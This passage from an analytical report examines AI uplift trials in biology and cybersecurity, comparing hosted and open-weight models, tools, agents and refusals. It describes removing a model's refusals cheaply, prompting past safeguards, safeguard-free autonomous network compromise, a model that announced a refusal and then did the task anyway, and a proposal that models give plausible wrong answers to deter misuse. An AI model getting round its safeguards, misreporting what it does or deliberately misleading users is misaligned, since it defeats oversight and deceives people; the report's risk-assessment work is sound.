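People can also get more out of a model by connecting it to other software, without retraining it. A language model on its own only produces text. Scaffolding is software that runs the searches or programs specified in that text and returns the results to the model, which then generates the next step. This loop can continue for hours.

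A trial in which people type questions into a chat window tests only one configuration of a model. The same weights can do more with a browser, which supplies facts that the model never learned. Code execution lets the model calculate an answer instead of guessing, and detect when a program fails. Specialist biology software can check a DNA sequence or predict a protein's shape. An agent program keeps track of a long task, so the user doesn't have to prompt each step.

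The models in the Active Site trial made mistakes with DNA that sequence software, which checks that kind of work reliably, would probably have caught. Participants could presumably have found such software online, but a novice would have to know that it was needed. Hong and colleagues mention a newer biology system, Biomni Lab, that makes significantly fewer such errors.

### What the participants had

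The main trials gave people quite different tools. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, had the broadest selection.

| Trial | What people with AI could use | What they could not use |
|---|---|---|
| RAND planning exercise | Internet and one of two chat models | The other chat model |
| OpenAI's 2024 study, expert half | Internet and a GPT-4 that did not refuse | Browsing and data analysis inside GPT-4 |
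| Scale AI and SecureBio study | Internet, several companies' models in one interface, and Gemini Deep Research | More than one Deep Research request an hour |
| Active Site trial | Internet and the models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Other AI products, such as GitHub Copilot, and any AI outside the sessions |

Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report by itself, was the closest thing to an agent in the trials. Otherwise, participants themselves looked things up, tried them out and decided what to ask next, as an agent would. This can work well when people have the right skills. The Scale AI study's largest gain was on a DNA-design task that involved programming, where participants with models scored 78% and those without scored 17%. All of them already knew Python, so they could run and correct the code a model wrote.

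On some other tasks, models scored higher alone than novices did using them. Models alone scored 49% on a test of molecular biology methods, while novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. A program that passed each question to a model and submitted its answer would have beaten the average participant on both tests. Novices with models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, scoring 28% compared with 21% for the best model alone, although a few participants had found some of its questions online.

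People in the Active Site trial also used the models lightly compared with software agents. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and each person's total over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, a model could use up to 100 million tokens on a single attempt at a simulated cyberattack, about 70 times the heaviest user's total. The counts are not strictly comparable, because an agent's total may include text that it rereads at every step, but the two kinds of study measure very different ways of using a model.

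Chatting more with the models would not necessarily have helped participants. In the Active Site trial, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

### Tools that raise scores and tools that do not

Whether a tool helps depends on what the model lacks. Browsing raised gpt-oss's biology scores but barely helped it with hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that 74% of the time, the version trained for hacking did not try to use the browser, even though it had been trained with one. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

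Browsing may also add less to uplift than it adds to a test score. A model tested alone has no other way to look things up, but participants in both arms of a trial can already search the internet.

Wallace and colleagues tried consensus with gpt-oss, in which the model answers a question several times and the most common answer counts. This did not improve its scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. This may be because voting makes a model more consistent but cannot supply missing knowledge. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of being right on one question with two possible answers and a 40% chance on another, the majority of five answers will be right 68% of the time on the first and 32% of the time on the second. The average is 50% with or without consensus.

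Retrying is more useful when there is a way to tell which attempt worked. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 14 attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

A hacker can often see immediately whether an attempt has worked, but a novice with 14 versions of a laboratory protocol has to run experiments to find out whether any of them work. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps by its own judgement, its hacking scores barely rose.

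The study used only basic scaffolding. It cites earlier work in which more elaborate software that tracks progress and delegates parts of a task to other agents improved performance. The study is therefore good evidence against gains from a few simple additions to one model, but much weaker evidence against gains from scaffolding in general.

SecureBio gave a stronger model more tools when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The first set of agentic tasks covered DNA design and programming a laboratory robot, and the model could run code and use biology software. GPT-5.5 outperformed the median human expert, though it sometimes made simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a program. The second set consisted of nine tasks in a protein-design project that used specialist models such as AlphaFold 3. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 was strong at combining biological knowledge with search, code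 and these models, but it refused so often that there were few usable results.

These scores measure the model and its tools together. Researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks without the tools to see how much the tools contributed. To measure the tools' effect on uplift, they also need to compare people who have only a chat window with people who have the full set of tools.

With the provider's filter off, GPT-5.5 refused less than 5% of the questions on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests but had high refusal rates on most of the protein-design tasks. Occasionally it announced a refusal and then did some or all of the task anyway. If hosted models generally refuse more as agents than as chatbots, removing refusals from an open-weight model would make a bigger difference to agentic work than to chat. This is far from certain, because the protein-design tasks had openly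 hazardous aims, which may explain the refusals better than the tools do, and the open-weight Beam model refused less as an agent than as a chatbot.

### Who would have the better tools

People can keep developing tools for an open-weight model long after its release. METR notes that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. GPT-5 came out midway through the Active Site trial, so participants used it before developers had had that long. Anyone with a model's weights can keep using the same version, so software written for it will not stop working because a provider has changed or withdrawn the model. A skilled person who builds a tool can also share it with everyone else who has the weights.

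Some open models are also very cheap to run. At the prices AISI quotes, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a user could make 71 with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek made less progress than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's simulated company network, and extra attempts help little if they all stall at the same step.

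Hosted products are more convenient than downloaded weights. Novices in the Scale AI study got a web research report by asking Deep Research for one. A person who has only the weights needs suitable hardware, access to a search service and software to connect the model to that service. Providers can also train their models to use the tools they sell.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different people at different times. A novice is probably better equipped with a hosted product in the months after a release. A skilled user, or a novice who waits for skilled users to share their work, may eventually do better with open weights.

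Anyone with API access can also connect a hosted model to other software, and much of that software works with several models. The lack of tools in a chat trial is therefore a reason to doubt that its findings apply to most later uses of AI, hosted or open. Open weights differ in that users can train the model on a particular tool, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and its browser, and no provider can see what an agent is doing and stop it.

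### Coding agents and specialist biology models

Building or altering specialist software used to take engineering skill that few novices had. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents are removing this barrier in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organisation GovAI. They focus on biological AI models, which learn from data such as DNA sequences or protein structures. Coding agents can help people use, alter or build these models.

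To test the second possibility, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, spent a weekend in March 2026 using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to try to repeat earlier work by Black and other colleagues. That work had partly restored what the developers of the genome model Evo 2 had left out of its training, and it had taken Black, an expert, several weeks. Lukosiute's version cost about $760 in computing, and Claude Code neither refused nor asked about the purpose of the work.

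The retrained model became much better at predicting the viruses in its new training data, with median perplexity falling from 3.61 to 2.44. On viruses held back for testing, perplexity fell from 3.60 to 3.09, a drop that could be due to chance (P = 0.10). Lukosiute stopped the training before the improvement had levelled off, so a longer run might have given a clearer result.

Righetti and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the experiment. There was no control group, and Lukosiute, an AI engineer, is not a typical novice. She also had training code that other researchers had published since Black did his work, so some of the time saved was not due to the agent. The agent made mistakes, including one it had already corrected in an earlier session, and gave up on problems until she urged it to continue. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from the altered Evo 2 low because other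 public models already perform better on relevant tasks. Their claim that the agent made the work easier is convincing, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

Agents may also help people build new models, which can take few engineers. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months. But good biological data is much harder to get than programming effort. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the computing for AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today, whereas the experimental data behind it cost about $12 billion to produce. They suspect that data will often remain the main obstacle, in which case better coding agents would add relatively little risk.

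In the Evo 2 experiment, a hosted agent altered an open-weight model. Anthropic could in principle detect and block such work, and Righetti and colleagues recommend that companies consider doing so. If the agent were also open-weight and sufficiently capable, no company could intervene. An ordinary chat trial measures what the chatbot tells people, so it would miss what an agent can do to another model.

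### When the model works alone

In the extreme case, a person only has to start the program. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a case in cybersecurity. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and it was the hardest AISI had built. Two of OpenAI's hosted models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

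Twelve successes out of 12 give a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 100% for the true success rate under the same conditions. Those conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Uplift to a person is no longer a useful measure of such a system. Suppose it succeeds every time, whoever starts it. A novice who could never have broken in unaided gains 100 percentage points, and the risk ratio is undefined because the success rate without the model is zero. A professional team that would have got in anyway gains nothing, even though both can buy the same break-in for perhaps $50. Their uplift figures differ only because of what they could do before. More informative questions are how often the system succeeds, what each success costs, how many copies can run at once and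 who can obtain it.

AI agents cannot yet replace the human in biology, because someone still has to do the physical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an early test of how much of a multi-week laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The test used harmless organisms and a simulation of an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning. For someone with an ordinary laboratory bench and no robots, the right thing to measure is still how much the model helps them.

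The Zero Energy result does not show that any open-weight model can do the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model AISI had tested on its new networks, did not complete the hardest one, presumably Zero Energy. Better scaffolding might not have been enough either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on a network that its successors always completed, which suggests that the model's own ability determined the outcome.

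The result does indicate what to expect if a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that a test without safeguards does not reflect how the models perform in public use, but such a test is realistic for open weights. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind hosted ones in cybersecurity, and in December it found that the gap had broadly held. If that continues, an open-weight model with this ability would appear in the first half of 2027. However, AISI warned in July that the past gap does not predict whether open models will match the sudden jumps that hosted models made in the spring of 2026.

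## Who took part, and who would misuse an open model

As long as a person has to do part of the work, uplift depends on what that person already knows and can do. Trials usually sort people into novices and experts by how much biology they know, but how much a model helps also depends on their skill at prompting it to get good answers and on whether they have the engineering skill to run and alter its weights. Someone with one of these skills may lack the others, such as a virologist who has little experience with chatbots or a programmer who fine-tunes models for a living but has no laboratory experience.

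### How each skill interacts with access

| Skill | With a hosted model | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Helps people use partial answers and notice mistakes | The same, and helps them choose data for capability fine-tuning |
| Prompting | Helps people get good answers and sometimes get past refusals | Still needed for good answers, but not for refusals once someone has removed them |
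| Engineering | Hardly needed | Needed to run and alter the model, unless someone else has done the work |

Refusals probably hold novices back more than experts. An expert who lacks one fact can often make do with a partial answer and find the rest in the literature. A novice may not know what is missing, and so needs the model to answer the whole question. Suppose a task requires ten pieces of information, of which the expert knows nine and the novice none, and the model refuses one question in five at random. The expert gets the missing piece 80% of the time. The novice's chance of getting all ten is:

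0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Removing the refusals raises both figures to 100%, a gain of 20 percentage points for the expert and 89 for the novice. The real difference between these gains is likely to be smaller, because novices can rephrase a question or try another model. The expert could even gain more than the novice if the one piece of information the expert lacks is what the model refuses most reliably. No trial described so far randomly assigned both novices and experts to models with or without refusals. OpenAI's 2024 study gave only its experts a model without refusals.

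A model's mistakes also harm novices more than experts. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed in September 2026 that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. If a downloaded model never refuses but makes more mistakes than the best hosted models, novices could gain more than experts from the lack of refusals but also lose more to the mistakes.

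The main trials gave participants a working model, so they did not test whether anyone could set one up. Setup could be an obstacle for a person using open weights alone. But engineering is the easiest skill to get from elsewhere, either from people who publish altered models or from coding agents. It is much harder to get the knowledge needed to judge whether an answer fits one's own experiment.

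### How novices did on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio, provides the clearest evidence that models help novices with written biology tasks. One cohort was ten people, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other cohort was 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who knew Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with models or with only the internet, usually on a single long coding task.

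Overall, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to Zhang and colleagues, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the difference in accuracy. About 5% of answers were correct without models, which gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and converting back gives:

0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 18%

Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect. Novices with models also beat experts, who could use the internet but not AI, on three of the four tests with expert scores.

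| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | | 25% | 33% |

The comparison favoured the novices, who could spend up to 90 minutes on each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. It also doesn't show how novices with models compare with experts who also have them. On a long virology design task, the only test where models did not help, participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so the models' usual help in finding the right literature was less useful.

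The study's greatest weakness is how few people took part. The ten people from the first cohort supplied all the answers on six of the eight tests, and at most two of them attempted each question, so a few unusually good or bad prompters could have shifted the results. Participants alternated between working with a model and without one, which let the study compare people with themselves. However, whatever they learned from a model may have helped them later without one, which would shrink the measured difference.

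These participants were novices in biology, but some had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Even so, models working alone often scored higher than participants who used them. About four fifths of the participants with models asked for a direct answer at some point, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This fits the idea that novices depend on the model to answer the whole question, since their own contribution often didn't improve the answer.

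If novices depend on direct answers, refusals should have held them back, but 89.6% were counted as having little difficulty with safeguards. That figure is weaker than it sounds because the researchers inferred it from participants' notes instead of asking about safeguards directly. They had a language model read the notes, and counted everyone whose notes did not describe a struggle with refusals or filters. The published percentages for people with models all fit a total of 77, though only 57 people took part, so the researchers may have counted some people once for each test. The same analysis flagged a refusal by a language model in the notes of 22% of control participants, who were not supposed to be using one.

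Participants could also switch models, and two of the four models that the researchers tested on their own on the long virology task refused most or all of the prompts. The 89.6% figure therefore suggests that safeguards rarely stop a novice who can choose among several companies' models, but it is much weaker evidence about a novice who has only the strictest one.

Scale AI suggests that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because people recognise a refusal and look elsewhere. Such answers would mislead novices far more than experts. The approach would also depend on the provider keeping control of the model, since anyone with the weights could try to train the behaviour away.

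### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

In the Los Alamos pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a harmless task that takes about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Each person could make two attempts.

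| Outcome | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If the model made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the first row, in either direction, would still appear about half the time. The last row is the fairest measure because the researchers defined success as detecting the product. In that row, the groups differ by one person.

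Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting another prompt. Both groups therefore received some expert knowledge, and the group with o1 may also have benefited from the experts' prompting skill. Someone working alone with an open model would have neither. The researchers doubt that anyone can recruit a truly representative group for such a study, and recommend recording participants' characteristics in detail instead. This is sensible, but ten people are too few to show which characteristics matter.

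### Biologists with doctorates

Most of the recent public evidence on experts comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's earlier trials used contract workers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In a later series, PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders scored each protocol and counted how many of 18 critical failures it contained, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure.

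In the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, the biologists used an early helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview adds the group sizes and two newer models.

| What the biologists used | People with the model | People in the control arm | Average score | Score relative to control | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
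| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | | | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | | | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | | | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | | | 4.3 |

Newer models generally did better, and biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those with only the internet. But Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5. This may be because people in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days rather than three, or it could be chance, since each group had ten people.

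The trend also depends on the measure. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97. Dividing each average score by its ratio gives control scores of about 0.27 and 0.34, so the gain over the control arm rose by nearly half, from 0.22 to 0.33. The control arm in the Opus 4.5 trial had twice as much time as in the Opus 4 trial and scored higher, which limited the rise in the ratio.

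For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had registered two results in advance that would signal an important increase in ability: a score more than twice the control arm's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The ratio of 1.97 fell just short, but with about ten people in each arm, it can't be distinguished from a ratio slightly above two. Five months later, Anthropic set the threshold for Mythos Preview at fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The model's average of 4.3 did not meet that threshold but would have met the earlier one. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the threshold, and a protocol with four critical failures would almost certainly not work. Even so, a reader told only that a model stayed below the company's threshold could easily miss the change.

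Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols as an agent, with no biologist involved, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures. So the biologists' knowledge added little or nothing on this task. A novice who started the same agent might get an equally good protocol, but would be less able to find its mistakes or carry it out.

It is also unclear whom these biologists represent. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used the trial to judge whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. For Mythos Preview, it listed a similar trial under known biological weapons, where it is mainly concerned about people who have only basic technical training. A biologist working for 16 hours does not closely resemble either group. Both groups can use a model once its developer publishes the weights, so the assessment has to cover both.

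### When someone else supplies the prompting

Anthropic's cards from later in 2026 describe an exercise in which one person supplies the subject knowledge and another does the prompting. In the version that Anthropic reported in June for Claude Mythos 5, six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outscored all three pairs with one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

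Six teams is a very small sample for that conclusion. If a team's background made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. They would do so somewhat less often if specialists had a modest edge, so the result is only weak evidence against such an edge. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, partly because they spotted technical problems that the model had missed. The graders still could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

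The two exercises make it plausible that a general biologist and a skilled prompter, using a strong model, can produce written work close to a specialist's. Neither exercise measured uplift, because no team worked without the model. Graders estimated that the June plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model, but nobody tested that. Every biologist worked with a skilled prompter, so the exercises don't show how much the prompters contributed.

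An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed for novel chemical or biological weapons. But it criticises how much that judgement depends on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry, with no outside check. For example, two of the chemists considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a score of zero.

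### Whether expert uplift comes first

Some researchers argue that trials should concentrate on experts. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial detects uplift in novices, experts may have had it for years. Past cases offer some support. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who worked on its weapons had graduate degrees, and the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a senior American biodefence researcher. The usual reply is that there are far more novices, so even a tiny improvement in their chances could matter more.

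Findings from Anthropic's testing seem to conflict on who benefits most. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview told Anthropic that it helps most where the user knows least, though one warned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. Both can be true, because a novice has more to gain on any one question, but an expert gets further in a project where every step has to work.

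An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a project has ten steps, and people without a model succeed at an unfamiliar step 10% of the time. All ten steps are unfamiliar to a novice. Only one is unfamiliar to an expert, who succeeds at each of the others 95% of the time. Without a model, the expert completes the project about 6% of the time (0.95⁹ × 0.1) and the novice one time in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). If one person in a million would attempt the project, that would be an average of 300 people among 300 million novices and 0.2 among 200,000 experts.

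| Success at an unfamiliar step with the model | Expert's gain, in points | Novice's gain, in points | Expected extra successes, all experts | Expected extra successes, all novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 38 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 8.5 |

With the weakest model, experts account for most of the added danger. With a model that gives users a 50% chance of completing an unfamiliar step, novices already account for about six times as much added danger as experts, although each novice has only a one in a thousand chance of finishing. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 8,000 novices per arm to detect the novices' gain, but only about 34 experts per arm to detect the experts' gain. Novices are therefore a concern because there are so many of them, but experts are the better group to watch for the first warning.

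The example simplifies by treating the steps as independent and assuming that a model helps equally with all of them. If an expert's main obstacle is equipment or materials, better advice may hardly help. Experts may also be more or less willing than other people to cause harm, and a few historical cases are not enough to tell. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. Whenever a project requires many steps to succeed, people who have already mastered most of them will show a measurable benefit sooner. This favours testing with experts before releasing a model's weights.

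The existing expert trials are too small to provide that warning. Detecting the 13-point gain in the first row would take about 105 experts per arm, roughly ten times as many as Anthropic used. Trials that score a written protocol need fewer people, because scores vary less than success-or-failure outcomes, but they don't test laboratory work.

### People whom no published trial has covered

No published trial appears to have measured how much models help trained biologists in a laboratory. The laboratory trials, at Active Site and Los Alamos, recruited people with little or no practical experience, and the expert trials ended with a written plan. The laboratory trials also left out people in between, such as biology students with a year or two of practical work, or technicians who are skilled at laboratory work but have never designed an experiment. These people may be the most important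 omission, because they already have some of the manual skill that novices lack and they far outnumber specialists.

Experts are harder to study than novices because they differ so much from one another. A crossover trial would reduce this problem by comparing each expert's performance with and without a model. Each expert would do two similar tasks, one under each condition, in random order. Researchers would still have to find two tasks of equal difficulty and allow for what people learn from the first.

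No trial has followed people who spent months practising with one fixed model, as users of open weights can. The Scale AI and SecureBio participants who knew Python used models hosted by companies, so they could not use their programming skill to modify them. No laboratory trial has tested a small group in which one person knows biology, another prompts well and a third can retrain the model. Such a group could gain more from open weights than any member would alone, because the engineer could adapt the model to the biologist's needs.

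Ordinary participants may also not try as hard as real attackers would. Most people who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. A bonus might bring their effort closer to a determined attacker's, but the Los Alamos researchers warn that payment could also attract people who approach the work differently. Greater effort would probably help the control group too, so it is unclear whether more determined participants would show more uplift or less.

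## Human trials run on open-weight models

Four published trials appear to have given people a model whose weights were already public or soon would be. They come closer than trials of hosted models to directly testing whether uplift findings apply to open-weight releases, but each lacks something a direct test would need.

### An altered Llama 2

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at MIT in which seventeen people had one to three hours to find out how someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Some knew no biology, while others were graduate students in synthetic biology. Each person questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest language model with public weights, and could also search the web. One version was Meta's ordinary chat model, and the other was a version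 that no longer refused requests and that the researchers had trained further on virology papers.

Altering the model cost about $220. Outside developers had already removed the refusals for about $200, and the virology training cost about $20 more but made no appreciable difference to the model's accuracy or capabilities. Gopal and colleagues estimate that renting the computing power to train Llama-2-70B from scratch would have cost $3 million to $6 million, so the alterations cost less than 0.01% of that.

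The researchers asked the 17 participants to make their pretended malicious purpose obvious, and 11 did so consistently. The ordinary model almost always refused these requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered model much more helpful. Nobody gathered all the information needed, though one person came very close. The researchers then found that the altered model could supply each missing piece if asked the right question. They judged that it could guide a user through the easiest route in about 30 minutes, provided the user could spot its errors.

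The organizers asked participants to be so blatant about their purpose in order to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. This also widened the gap between the two versions, because a real attacker would probably hide their purpose. According to Gopal and colleagues, the ordinary model had the same capabilities but was much harder to get answers from. The hackathon is therefore good evidence that refusals can hide most of a model's capabilities, and that removing them costs very little.

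### The missing internet group

The main criticism of the hackathon is that it had no internet-only group. Nobody knows how far the same people would have got in three hours with a search engine, and some of what they learned may have come from the web. Some critics expected a search engine to help more than Llama 2, whose invented facts and citations wasted much of the participants' time. Others argued that even such a group would be too weak a comparison, because a real attacker can also read textbooks, take a course or hire someone with the right training.

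Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that a model saves people the work of finding and understanding information, even if the information is available elsewhere, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy and feasible. This is plausible, but a control group could have tested it by measuring how much time the model saved. In the online discussion that followed, one of the researchers agreed that a control study would be worthwhile and said the paper did not settle whether the open models of the day were worse than internet search. The researcher's main concern was that later models would be more capable.

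That concern was reasonable, but a trial of Llama 2 could not show how much a later model would help. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) found the same gap in most past studies of misuse, which had not clearly assessed marginal risk. It defines marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search.

### Meta's hacking trial

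Meta's trials of Llama 3 did include an internet-only comparison. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 62 Meta employees tried to break into practice computers. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour attacking one computer with a search engine, then an hour attacking another with a search engine and Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. Reviewers checked how many of the four attack phases each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining full control.

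| Group | Change in phases completed with Llama 3 | Average time saved per comparable phase | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more (39 against 32) | 9 min 12 s | 0.34 |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s | 0.75 |

No novice completed all four phases, with or without the model. Of the 124 phases that the 31 novices could have completed in each hour, the share they completed rose from 26% to 31% with the model. Treating the phases as independent gives a risk ratio of 1.22, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.8. The interval is rough because each novice contributed several phases, but it suggests that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could detect only large effects.

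Everyone also used Llama 3 second. Practice in the first hour may have made the model look more helpful than it was, while fatigue or a meeting after the session may have made it look less helpful. The researchers randomised which computer people attacked first. This balanced the difficulty of the two tasks but not the effect of practice. The experts followed the same order and did not improve, but they had less to learn from an hour's practice. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their later trial for Amazon by having one group use the model from the start.

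Participants' opinions of the model were a poor guide to its effect. Of the 31 novices, 22 felt that it helped them learn faster or more efficiently, but people's ratings were very weakly related to the time they saved. This is also a reason for caution about the hackathon, where much of the evidence that the altered model was more useful came from participants' impressions.

Wan and colleagues call the model "unmoderated" and report the results as a test without guardrails, so any separate safety filter was presumably off. It is less clear whether they had also removed Llama 3's refusal training. They say they used helpful-only versions for a different test, on deceptive emails. Refusal training would probably have made little difference here, since the tasks were legal exercises on a training site.

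The tools were a greater limitation. Llama 3 had no connection to the practice computers, so participants had to copy text between the chat window and their own terminal. These computers were also among the easiest on the site, and harder ones might have given a different result.

### Meta's chemical and biological trial

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a second trial, in which pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control pairs had only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers, and software for running code and calculations. These tools were better than those in most of the hosted trials.

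Experts scored each plan on its scientific accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size tested, or for chemical or biological scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

This trial's design is the most relevant of the four because it combined an open-weight model with useful tools and a separate control group. However, Meta published too little to show how much uplift the trial rules out. It did not report the number of pairs, their scores or a confidence interval. It mentioned a "robust power analysis" but not the effect size the trial could detect, so "no significant uplift" could mean a precise estimate near zero or a very uncertain one.

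*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also doesn't report whether Llama 3 could refuse requests during the trial. If it could, some pairs may have given up on it, as RAND's teams did with LLM A, and the result would be weak evidence about a copy without refusals.

Meta found no significant uplift, as did RAND and OpenAI in the trials they published in 2024. This agreement is weak evidence that access makes no difference, because the trials were small or reported in little detail. It therefore only superficially supports applying hosted findings to open models.

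Meta published even less about Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. The model card mentions tests of whether Llama 4 could help malicious actors with chemical and biological weapons, but gives no participant numbers or results, so outsiders cannot use it to judge human uplift.

### Beam and Kimi K3

In the most recent of the four trials, Reflection compared two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 20 participants without scientific or technical training, ten for each model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria.

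| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People who scored above zero | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the group's average would fall from 6.6 to 1.1. Only three people in the trial scored anything. If the models were equally helpful, at least two of those three would be in the Kimi K3 group half the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence that Beam is the safer model.

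The trial had no group working without a model, so it cannot support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. The participant who scored 56 matters more for safety than the median score of zero. That person may have been unusually able, or may have found a good way of using Kimi K3 that others could copy. An internet-only group would have given some idea of how often novices reach such a score without a model.

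The report does not mention removing either model's refusals. Beam refused far more of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than Kimi K3 did, so refusals may have held back the Beam group more. Refusals probably don't explain all the zeros, because eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 also scored zero. These novices may not have known what to ask, or five hours may have been too short.

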